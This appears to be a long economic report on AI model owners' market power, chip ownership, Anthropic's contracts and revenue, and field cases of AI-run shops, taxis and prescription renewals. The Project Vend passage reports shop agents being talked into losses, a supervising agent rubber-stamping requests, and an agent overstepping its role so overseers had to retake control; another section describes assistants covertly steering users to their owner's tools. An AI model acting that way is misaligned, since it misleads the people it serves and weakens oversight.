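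*Input Price Discrimination and Vertical Integration* (Cowan, 2026) compares an integrated monopolist that favors its own retailer with one that must charge every retailer the same price. When retailers choose quantities, favoritism raises both consumer surplus and total welfare. The result reverses if suppliers compete and the favoritism takes the form of refusing to supply. So evidence that a model owner treats its own product better than its customers' products does not by itself show that anyone buying the software is worse off.

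### How much worse the service gets

A companion paper to *The Inference Bottleneck*, from April 2026, puts these forces into equations for AI. It begins with the quality of an application:

Q = αq + (1 − α)e

Here q is the quality of the model owner's service, including its speed, reliability, features and how much text the model can take in at once. e is the effort the application's maker puts in, and α is the weight of the service in the overall product. Customers choose among applications by the logit rule, under which a better product wins a larger share of customers but never all of them.

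The model owner's profit is the margin on its own application times that application's market share, plus API fees from rivals, minus the cost of its own effort and of the service it provides. Each rival pays a fee p if it uses the model, which it does with probability ρ. A 1 percent improvement in service quality q raises ρ by η percent, so a high η means that rivals are quick to leave if service gets worse. Providing service of quality q costs γq²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

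If m is the owner's margin, s₀ its own market share and s the share of each rival, the most profitable service for its own application is

q₀ = α m s₀(1 − s₀)/γ,

and the most profitable service for a rival satisfies

γq = pρη/q − α m s₀s.

The left-hand side of the second equation is the cost of serving the rival slightly better. The first term on the right is the extra fee income from the improvement. The last term is the profit the owner loses when customers leave its own application for the rival.

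This example holds market shares fixed and uses values chosen only for illustration: α = 0.75, m = 0.5, s₀ = 0.4, s = 0.1, γ = 0.1, p = 0.15 and ρ = 0.5.

| Rivals' readiness to leave (η) | Service for the owner's application | Service for rivals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | at least as good | none |

The owner stops gaining from discrimination once η passes about 1.26. The gap widens when the service matters more to users or when the owner earns a higher margin on its own application. It narrows when API fees are higher, because each rival is then worth more as a customer.

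A gap in service is weak evidence of the owner's motive. If the owner in the first row did not want to win its rivals' customers, the last term of the equation would disappear and rivals would get 0.61 instead of 0.54. The wish to take their business accounts for only 0.07 of the 0.36 gap. The rest arises because the owner earns more from good service in its own application than in a rival's. In practice, a shortage of chips could also slow service. The companion paper proposes a test that sends identical requests through an owner's application and through its API at the same time of day, and it notes that as of April 2026 no public data measured such gaps systematically.

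The model probably overstates the owner's incentive to take business from rivals. A rival in the model pays the same fee however much it sells, whereas API customers usually pay by the amount of text they process. Under usage-based pricing, an owner that wins a customer from a rival loses the fees that customer generated, so its gain in the example would be nearer 0.35 than 0.5. The equations for service also don't let a rival cut its price in response, which is what mattered in Mandy and Sappington's work. In addition, market shares would shift as quality changed.

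The companion paper also estimates gaps for named companies, but these figures don't follow from its formula. For Google it uses α = 0.80, a margin of 0.40 and γ = 1. A share multiplied by one minus that share can't exceed 0.25, so the best service for Google's own application is at most 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 0.08. The gap can't exceed 0.08 either, yet the paper reports 0.27. With the paper's standard values for the remaining inputs, rivals would get service of about 0.19, better than Google's own. The mechanism is sound, though limited, but the ranking of companies and the estimates of social cost based on it aren't reliable.

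### Good terms early, worse terms later

An owner may treat its customers well until they depend on it. Besanson and Celani trace the phrase for this pattern, "open early / closed late", to remarks by Melissa Holyoak, a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission. In the companion paper's version, rivals pay to build their products on the model in the first period, and the owner gives them the same service as its own application. Switching would then cost them money, so in the second period the owner can worsen the service until they would do just as well by leaving. If the software company could earn $100,000 a year on another model, and moving there would cost $30,000, the owner can push its profit down to $70,000. A company that foresees this may never build on the model.

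*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds a less uniform pattern. In the paper's model, an incumbent developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to be, meaning how much of its documentation, tools and weights it publishes. Openness makes the incumbent's AI model cheaper for a customer to adapt, but some of what the customer can reuse also makes a competitor's model cheaper to adopt when one arrives in the second period. The customer also learns the quirks of the incumbent's model by using it, and this experience is worthless elsewhere. The parameter k measures how strongly such learning lowers the customer's later costs. The customer stays if k times its first-period use of the incumbent's model is at least as large as the incumbent's openness.

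The table shows the formulas' results for an illustrative set of values from Xu and colleagues, with fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. The strategy names are also theirs.

| | Weak learning (k = 0.1) | Stronger (k = 0.2) | Strongest (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's strategy | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
| Fee in the first period | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Openness in the first period | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.29 |
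| Customer's choice in the second period | Leaves | Stays | Stays |
| Customer's profit over both periods | 35.5 | 19.0 | 40.5 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent gains too little from keeping the customer, so it opens up fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. In the middle column, the incumbent holds the customer back by publishing less, which raises the customer's costs now and makes leaving less attractive later. The customer does worst in this case. When learning is strong, the incumbent cuts its fee to encourage as much early use as possible. The customer ends up more firmly tied to the incumbent, but also richer, than in either of the other cases.

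The last column is too optimistic. Xu and colleagues restrict k to a range in which the incumbent could not keep the customer at the high fee in the second period, because the newcomer charges the low one. This excludes the late price increase that customers fear most. They also assume that the customer chooses its effort without looking ahead. The model does show that dependence need not hurt the customer if a cheap alternative remains available, and that the incumbent finds it harder to keep customers whose experience carries over to other models.

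The same trade-off applies to mergers in their model. If the incumbent buys its customer, the fee between them disappears, but the merged company gives up the chance to use a cheaper rival model. Consumers gain from the merger when learning is strong and can lose when it is weak. A rule that forces the incumbent to be fully open can also backfire, because an incumbent that can no longer hope to keep the customer has no reason to offer it a low fee.

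### Assistants that choose the supplier

An owner can take business from other companies without serving them badly. Suppose the bakery's manager asks a general-purpose assistant to find a tool for staff rosters, and the assistant picks the one its owner sells. The maker of a better tool loses the sale even if it has never rented a model from that owner. In the companion paper, the assistant's bias toward its owner's tools grows with the owner's profit on them, with users' inattention, and with the difficulty of checking afterwards why the assistant chose as it did.

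Hidden promotion is hard to detect even in simple cases. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that advises a shopper to check reviews before buying, which may be neutral guidance or may promote a particular review site. A label would help only if someone could tell the two apart. The bakery's manager is in a worse position than the shopper, because an agent that orders supplies on its own may never show her the alternatives.

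### Models kept for chosen partners

The companion paper's last extension concerns an owner that sells a good model to everyone and keeps a better one for selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two numbers describe the arrangement. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the two models as a fraction of the better one's capability. Exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't get the better model. If either number is zero, nobody is at a disadvantage. The paper argues that the owner's gain from holding back its competitors rises with either number, provided the other is positive.

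This result is weaker than the one about slow service. The argument includes the customers that the owner's applications gain from excluded rivals, but omits the fees those rivals would have paid for the better model. Once those fees are included, the owner faces the same trade-off as before, and the Chicago School's objection applies again. An owner with a much better model may earn more by selling it to everyone at a high price than by withholding it from most buyers. The advantage also lasts only until another developer releases an equally good model, whereas the paper holds that it lasts for as long as the owner withholds its own.

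An owner may also restrict access for reasons unrelated to competition. The paper accepts that if unrestricted release would cause serious harm, for example by helping attackers break into computer systems, and limited release would prevent most of it, the restriction can benefit society even though it also benefits the owner. Because a restriction for safety and a restriction for profit can look the same from outside, the paper examines whether the owner explains the restriction publicly, gives access to everyone with a comparable need, including its competitors, and states the technical conditions under which it will release the model more widely. Whatever the owner's reason, a cybersecurity company loses business if it can't get the model its competitor uses.

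### Rival suppliers and software that switches between them

Nearly all of these strategies become less attractive when customers have an alternative. Rey and Tirole show that an owner whose input has an inferior substitute will usually want to keep supplying its competitors to some extent. Suppose the software company could use an open-weight model instead, at an extra cost of $20 per bakery. If the model owner refuses to serve it, the company switches and keeps competing, and the owner earns nothing from it. If the owner instead sells it access for slightly under $20 per bakery, competition stays much the same and the owner collects the fee. Once the software company has built its product around the owner's model, it would have to pay to switch on top of the extra $20 per bakery, so the owner can charge more or deliver less.

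Software that spreads requests over several models reduces that cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes platforms that forward each request and lower the price by making providers compete on their rates. It proposes a platform where providers would compete for each task at a guaranteed level of quality. In the service model, a software company that can redirect its requests within seconds has a high η. In the example above, raising η from 0.5 to 1.5 was enough to remove the gap.

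*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, already commonly use several models. Their developers chose a service that makes switching easy, so other companies may switch less readily. Fradkin also found that some new models draw users from competitors while others attract new users, and inferred that the models differ enough for their providers to keep some power over prices.

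Routing software works best for tasks that several models do equally well. It helps less when a company has spent a year fitting an agent's instructions to one model, and not at all when a customer needs a capability only one supplier has. The company that runs the routing software also decides which models are eligible and how to rank them. If it sells its own model, it has the same reason to favor that model as the owner of an assistant has to favor its own tools.

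## Estimates of who owns the chips and models, and who gets paid

An AI supplier can profit from treating its customers badly only if they can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. For chips, whether they can depends first on how many owners there are. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

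Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the most AI computing capacity, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those come from the TPU, a chip Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data weren't final, so its latest ownership shares predate the very large contracts of that year.

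### How the estimates are made

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses sellers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, and then divides the chips among buyers. For Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the total, Epoch AI starts from the company's statements that its few largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Outside analysts have estimated each customer's share of that half. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

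Epoch checks these splits against what the buyers spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta had still accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen. That seemed unlikely because Meta was investing so heavily in AI that year, so Epoch raised the figure to about 13 percent. Epoch attributes custom chips to the companies that commission them, and estimates xAI's fleet from the capacity of its data centers.

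Epoch AI's estimates have wide margins. It runs its model many times with different plausible inputs, and in 90 percent of the runs Google's TPUs total between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts chips to this unit by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. It cautions that the conversion is rough, because memory and software can make a chip better or worse than that for a given job.

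Epoch also counts chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these would have been running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The rise from 63 to 71 percent is probably real, but it may not continue, because Nvidia reported that sales to its other customers grew faster than sales to the hyperscalers in the quarter ending in January 2026.

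### Who uses the chips

A separate set of estimates covers the companies that train and run the leading models. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
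| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI, partly with investors |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million, or about 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. The rest were used for tasks such as ranking posts and advertisements, generating video, and running smaller developers' models.

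OpenAI's figure is among the firmer ones because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it used, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic's figure depends partly on an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts in an internal OpenAI memo. The estimates for Google's and Meta's labs have wide ranges because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips among AI research, cloud customers and advertising.

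OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing hardware they use, probably mainly because they lack the money to buy it. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A company spending that much would struggle to also buy years' worth of chips in advance, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had cash, sites and electricity. Renting was still a choice, since xAI built its own data centers with investors' money, but it was the easier option for a young company.

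### A concentration index

The usual measure of industry concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the owners' percentage shares. It is 10,000 when one owner holds everything and 100 when a hundred owners hold equal shares. US antitrust authorities generally call a market moderately concentrated when the index is between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated above that.

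Google owned about 25 percent of the chips, and Meta owned 11.5 percent (2.3 million of 20 million H100-equivalents). That leaves 34.5 percent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. The index depends on how those three divided it, but the possible range is limited because none of them owned more than Google. The table shows an even split and an extremely uneven one, assuming that no owner outside the five had more than 5 percent.

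| Owner | Even split (percent) | Square | Uneven split (percent) | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 | 625 | 25 | 625 |
| Meta | 11.5 | 132 | 11.5 | 132 |
| Microsoft | 11.5 | 132 | 25 | 625 |
| Amazon | 11.5 | 132 | 9.5 | 90 |
| Oracle | 11.5 | 132 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else (29 percent in all) | tiny shares | near 0 | up to 5 each | 141 |
| **Index** | | **about 1,150** | | **about 1,610** |

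Oracle certainly owned some chips, so the true figure is somewhere between the two. Anywhere in that range, ownership counts as moderately concentrated.

The index is low even though five companies have 71 percent of the stock, because squaring the shares gives much more weight to one large owner than to several medium-sized ones. A single company with 71 percent would contribute 5,041 points, while five equal companies with the same total would contribute 1,008. The index treats the five as competitors, which is reasonable if a customer turned away by one can go to another.

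Many of these chips aren't available to new customers. Meta has no cloud business, so a software company that needs somewhere to run a model can't rent any of Meta's 11.5 percent share. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud division, and part of that half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Amazon can't offer them to anyone else while that contract lasts. An index for the capacity a new customer could rent next month might be far higher or lower than 1,600, but nobody has published the data needed to calculate it.

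The index also leaves out the companies that design and manufacture the chips. Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute, but it sells them, so Epoch counts them as the buyers'. The count also gives no share to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia, Google and others. In a shortage, either company can influence who expands by choosing whose orders to fill first. An owner's share of chips is therefore a poor measure of its market power unless we also know who else could supply its customers, and how soon.

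### Shareholders, suppliers, shops and rivals

The index treats every owner as independent, but the large companies have close ties across the layers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, own part of it, compete with it, and sell Claude to their own cloud customers (Rijo 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Nvidia also owns shares in Anthropic and designs many of the chips that Anthropic rents from other companies.

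Anthropic calls the holders of its non-voting stock "primarily strategic business partners". The group grew at the November 2026 share sale. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), seven chip and cloud suppliers committed $26 billion to this stock. Google and Nvidia promised $10 billion each, and the rest was to come from Microsoft, TSMC Partners and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom and Micron. Amazon kept some older loans that it can convert into shares. Converting all of them would have raised its stake from 14.7 to 23.8 percent.

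Contracts limit Amazon's stake in Anthropic to 12 percent and Google's to 14.99 percent, but Zinner notes that each investor can waive its own limit. The limits therefore don't protect Anthropic from either investor. Amazon's stake was above 12 percent after the sale, so its limit evidently didn't bind it. Amazon and Google don't control the company because their shares carry no votes, and the shares generally gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

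The suppliers' loans and funding promises give them more bargaining power. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. Amazon promised up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments. Each becomes available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon, which gives Anthropic a reason to expand on Amazon's machines.

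Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, leases chips to Anthropic and will lend it up to $42 billion by accepting notes instead of rent payments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom adds interest of 9 percent a year to the debt, or 13 percent on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. These leases could lower the five hyperscalers' share of the world's chips, since Broadcom isn't one of them.

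Anthropic's largest commitments are for rented computing capacity. Its first public filing, on October 26, 2026, listed minimum payments of $114.5 billion to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these amounts even if it doesn't use the machines. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company raised Google's figure to $121.3 billion a week later, bringing the total to $276.2 billion. Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft doesn't deliver. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's total purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, most of them for computing.

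These contracts also make suppliers dependent on their customers. Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19 percent of the roughly $578 billion in future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by a small news service, attributes $730.4 billion of signed contracts to OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The tally adds maximum amounts to minimum ones, so its total is only a rough guide to scale. If either developer ran short of money, its suppliers would need to find other customers for their buildings and chips.

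Anthropic has begun to reduce its dependence on the three cloud providers. Forlini describes a program called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners find the land and power and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the capacity. This would make Anthropic less dependent on companies that sell competing models, but it would still need the chip designers and would be committed to multi-year leases.

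Competing developers also rent chips from one another. Google rents them to Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all of which compete with Gemini, and SpaceX rents them to Anthropic and Google. So far, these owners have preferred collecting rent to denying rivals chips, much as the Chicago School's argument about foreclosure would predict. This is only weak evidence for the argument, because they signed most of these contracts while they were spending enormous sums on data centers and wanted customers to help pay for them. An owner that needed every chip for its own products might not renew a rival's contract.

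Filings give an incomplete picture of these ties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but both sides named only four of them. For instance, Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but didn't mention Akamai in its prospectus. The US Federal Trade Commission, which can demand documents, has studied earlier partnerships of this kind.

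### Where a customer's dollar goes

In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A business that already buys storage from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill. Amazon or Google collects the money and keeps a fee. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting on the confidential draft prospectus, puts the fees for 2025 at about $351 million on sales of $2.16 billion, or 16 cents per dollar. The two clouds were also responsible for collecting 60 percent of what customers owed Anthropic at the end of that year.

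Anthropic then has to pay for the computing. In the third quarter of 2026 its compute and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion, against revenue of $17.0 billion, which is 58 cents per dollar. If the 2025 fee rate still applied, a dollar spent on Claude through a marketplace would divide roughly as follows:

- 16 cents to the cloud company whose marketplace made the sale
- 58 cents for compute and infrastructure, much of it to the same few clouds
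- 26 cents for Anthropic's staff, its other costs and any profit

The split is approximate, since it combines two years and uses an average for computing that covers research as well as customers' requests. It also shows revenue, not profit, and the cloud companies must pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of their share. Comparisons with OpenAI also need care, because Anthropic counts the customer's whole dollar as revenue and the marketplace fee as an expense. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's sales by billions. Anthropic replies that the accounting rules require this method because it sets the price and delivers the service.

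Anthropic's shareholders have so far gained more from its growth than the company has earned from its operations. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investment in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was $974 million, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a loss for the third. But Amazon's gain was mostly on paper and depends on what investors expect Anthropic to earn later.

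### Why training favors large developers

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* why the market for large models might end up with few suppliers. A developer must pay for chips, data and researchers before it sells anything, but can copy the finished weights for almost nothing. If training costs $1 billion, that is $100 per customer for a developer with 10 million customers and $10 for one with 100 million. The larger developer can charge less or spend more on its next model, and either will bring in more customers. The same model can also write contracts, plan bakery rosters and check invoices, so one training run serves many industries.

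Copying the weights is cheap, but running them is less so. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Zinner puts the whole compute and infrastructure bill at 55 percent of revenue, or roughly $9 billion. Most of the bill therefore went to things that one more customer wouldn't have made more expensive, chiefly research and training. (Kahn's separate figure of $9.7 billion for research computing is larger than that whole bill, so it probably includes other research costs.)

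Several things work against concentration. Developers have to keep spending on training, because a model loses customers when a better one comes out. Cloud providers have reason to support more than one developer, and Microsoft and Amazon each supply both OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models, which are not far behind the leading models, give customers a cheaper alternative. Korinek and Vipra themselves described competition among the leading developers as fierce, despite the economies of scale.

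Rapid growth can also make a developer less efficient for a while. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but its computing bill rose by about 77 percent. It had spent $5 billion on short-term capacity. Computing costs can grow faster than sales even though copying a model's weights is cheap.

Epoch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take up more of the world's compute. The two companies probably used 15 to 20 percent of the compute running at the end of 2025. If they began at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach some 80 percent within five. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration. Well before then, the supply of chips would limit their growth.

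### Who earns when AI does the work

In 1817 David Ricardo argued that landlords collect high rents because good farmland is scarce, however little they do to grow the corn. The same reasoning applies to AI. If software can do a task for $5, nobody will pay a person much more than that for the same work. The income the person used to earn goes partly to customers, through lower prices, and partly to the owners of whatever inputs are still scarce.

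Whether that means models or chips depends on how easily each can be replaced. Suppose customers value a finished task at $5, and the chip time for it costs $1 to provide. In the first row of the table, two developers have equally good models. In the second, one developer's model is weaker and does work worth only $2.

| | Too few chips for everyone | Plenty of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good models | Chip owners gain $4, developers nothing, customers nothing | Chip owners gain nothing, developers nothing, customers $4 |
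| One clearly better model | Chip owners gain $1, its developer $3, customers nothing | Chip owners gain nothing, its developer $3, customers $1 |

When the models are equally good and chips are scarce, the developers bid against each other for chip time until it costs $5 and they have nothing left. When one model is better, the weaker model's developer can't pay more than $2, so the better model's developer outbids it and keeps the other $3. When chips are plentiful, competition lowers the price of chip time to its cost of $1. The better model's developer must then leave customers as well off as the weaker model would, so it charges $4. A developer earns the difference in value between its model and the next best, which gives it a good reason to keep spending on research.

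The gains from AI may go to people who supply something scarce other than AI. If every bakery chain can rent an equally good agent, the agent gives none of them an advantage, but there is still only one shop by the station, and its landlord can raise the rent by most of what the agent saves. People who hold a rarely granted license, or who do work that customers insist on having done by a person, can likewise charge more.

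The accounts available for 2026 suggest that the scarcest input was chips already installed and running. By May, renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30 percent more than at the start of the year. Epoch thinks Anthropic may be paying SpaceX a large premium for Colossus 1, whose main attraction was that it was ready to use. Anthropic's swing to a loss after renting $5 billion of short-term capacity fits the same pattern. Much of the gain from scarce chips seems to go to Nvidia, which designs them. Its operating profit was about 62 percent of revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025, a margin no AI developer has come close to.

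Good models also earn a lot, but their developers spend the money. Serving customers took only about 15 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, so the company could have made a very large profit for a short time by giving up research. It would then have lost customers as competitors released better models. The developer does earn the $3 shown in the table, but it has to keep spending to stay ahead, and that money goes largely to chip owners.

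Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Running 1.9 gigawatts of data centers for a year takes about 16.6 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $1.3 billion at 8 cents each. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and it reached 1.9 gigawatts only at the end of that year, so electricity came to less than a tenth of that spending. But even cheap electricity can be scarce where a data center needs it. A company with a finished building and a working grid connection can charge more because a competitor would need years to get the same.

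This may not last. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and high prices encourage the chip industry to build more. If supply catches up with demand, chip owners would be the first to lose their extra income. Developers would gain only if their models still differed enough for customers to care which one they used.

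## Field records of machines, farms and shops run by software

Estimates of who owns chips and models show who could influence production. Finding out who makes the daily decisions requires looking at particular businesses, and few AI-run businesses have left public records. Official statistics help little because the US Census Bureau's regular business survey asks firms whether they use AI, but not whether AI makes their decisions. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus and a driverless taxi company would both answer yes.

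The documented cases suggest that AI-run production was still rare in 2026. Driverless taxis are the largest example. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, says it provided about 15 million rides in 2025. The other cases are a few experimental shops and cafés, and some medical pilots in which doctors still check much of the work. Ordinary software has controlled tractors and online marketplaces for much longer, so those industries offer better evidence of how software owners use their power.

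| Operation | Who owns the machine or business | Who owns the software | Who can change or stop it | Who has the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shops | Anthropic and Andon Labs, as partners | Anthropic (the model), Andon Labs (much of the rest) | Both companies | Anthropic, at least |
| Waymo's taxis | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo and regulators | Waymo |
| A customer's Tesla | The customer | Tesla | The customer can park it, Tesla can change its software | Largely Tesla |
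| Doctronic's prescription renewals | Doctronic | Doctronic | Doctronic and the state of Utah | Doctronic, which reports to the state |
| A John Deere tractor | The farmer | Deere | The farmer chooses the work, Deere supplies the software | Deere, at least for dealers' repairs |

### Shops with an AI manager

In the first phase of Project Vend, an AI agent running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cited the shop as a business that an AI agent had failed to run at a profit. But Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer versions of Claude and given the agent better tools, such as an inventory system that showed what each item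 had cost. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it started, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. A business that uses one copy of a model to supervise another may therefore get little independent checking.

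The agents also made mistakes that could have had legal consequences. They were ready to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. One agent offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When employees voted on a name for the chief executive, the agent announced that one employee had won the actual job, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

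The agent could choose products and set prices, but it could not pay for anything and needed a person's approval for each purchase. Andon Labs built the equipment and stocked the shelves in San Francisco, while Anthropic supplied the model and employed the customers. No outside business depended on Anthropic's terms, so the project is much better evidence about an agent's competence than about a model owner's power.

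Andon Labs later opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an agent named Luna decides what to sell and how much to charge, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs signed the three-year lease. Luna has authority over the stock only because the company granted it, so Andon Labs is the owner in Hart's sense, even though the shop's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and Luna its owner.

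The Stockholm café is closer to the bakery chain, because Andon Labs runs it on a model that belongs to Google. Its recorded problems arose because the agent didn't know the premises. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The agent also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches, because fresh ones kept spoiling. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They had the local knowledge that the agent lacked, which is the kind Hayek had in mind.

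### Taxis owned by the operator and cars owned by customers

Waymo owns its cars and driving software and decides where the cars go, which makes problems easier to correct. In late 2025 it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles after some had passed stopped school buses, and it could install the new version without persuading thousands of car owners. But one decision can also stop every car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor controlled by General Motors, in October 2023. General Motors ended its funding for Cruise's taxi service a year later.

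Tesla has sold cars with the promise that they would one day drive themselves and earn money. In October 2016, it told buyers of the self-driving option on its order page that they could share the car with friends and family, but could use it for paid rides only on Tesla's network. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would keep 25 to 30 percent of the fares. The customer would pay for the car and bear the risk that it would lose value, while Tesla would set the terms on which the car could earn money.

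Tesla used its own cars when it began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025. The 2016 condition therefore shows what a software owner can reserve for itself, but it is little evidence of how Tesla would treat thousands of people who depended on fares. Those people would be in a weaker position than the bakery, which can keep its ovens and switch to another agent, because a Tesla owner has no practical way to install Waymo's driving software.

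### Prescriptions under a state's supervision

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor had already issued. The state waived some of its rules for the pilot. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, each renewal costs $4, and a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system may renew prescriptions by itself, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10 percent.

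The system needed human approval for at least the first several months. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report written about three months in, says that a licensed practitioner still authorized every request. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but had no robust evidence of benefits either. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written after further results came out in May, still places the pilot in its first phase.

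A second company, Nolla Health, received permission for its AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that in the first stage, which covers 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription. In the second, which covers 500, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the last, physicians check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from treatments that Nolla has approved, which leaves it less freedom than the shop agents had.

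The state has far more control over these services than a customer usually has over a supplier. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either side withdraw at any time for any reason, and lets the state's AI office demand further safeguards. The draft also requires monthly reports and forbids Doctronic to sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymous form. Nolla's somewhat different agreement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign any change to the approved plan and forbids Nolla to exclude its liability for harm in its terms of use.

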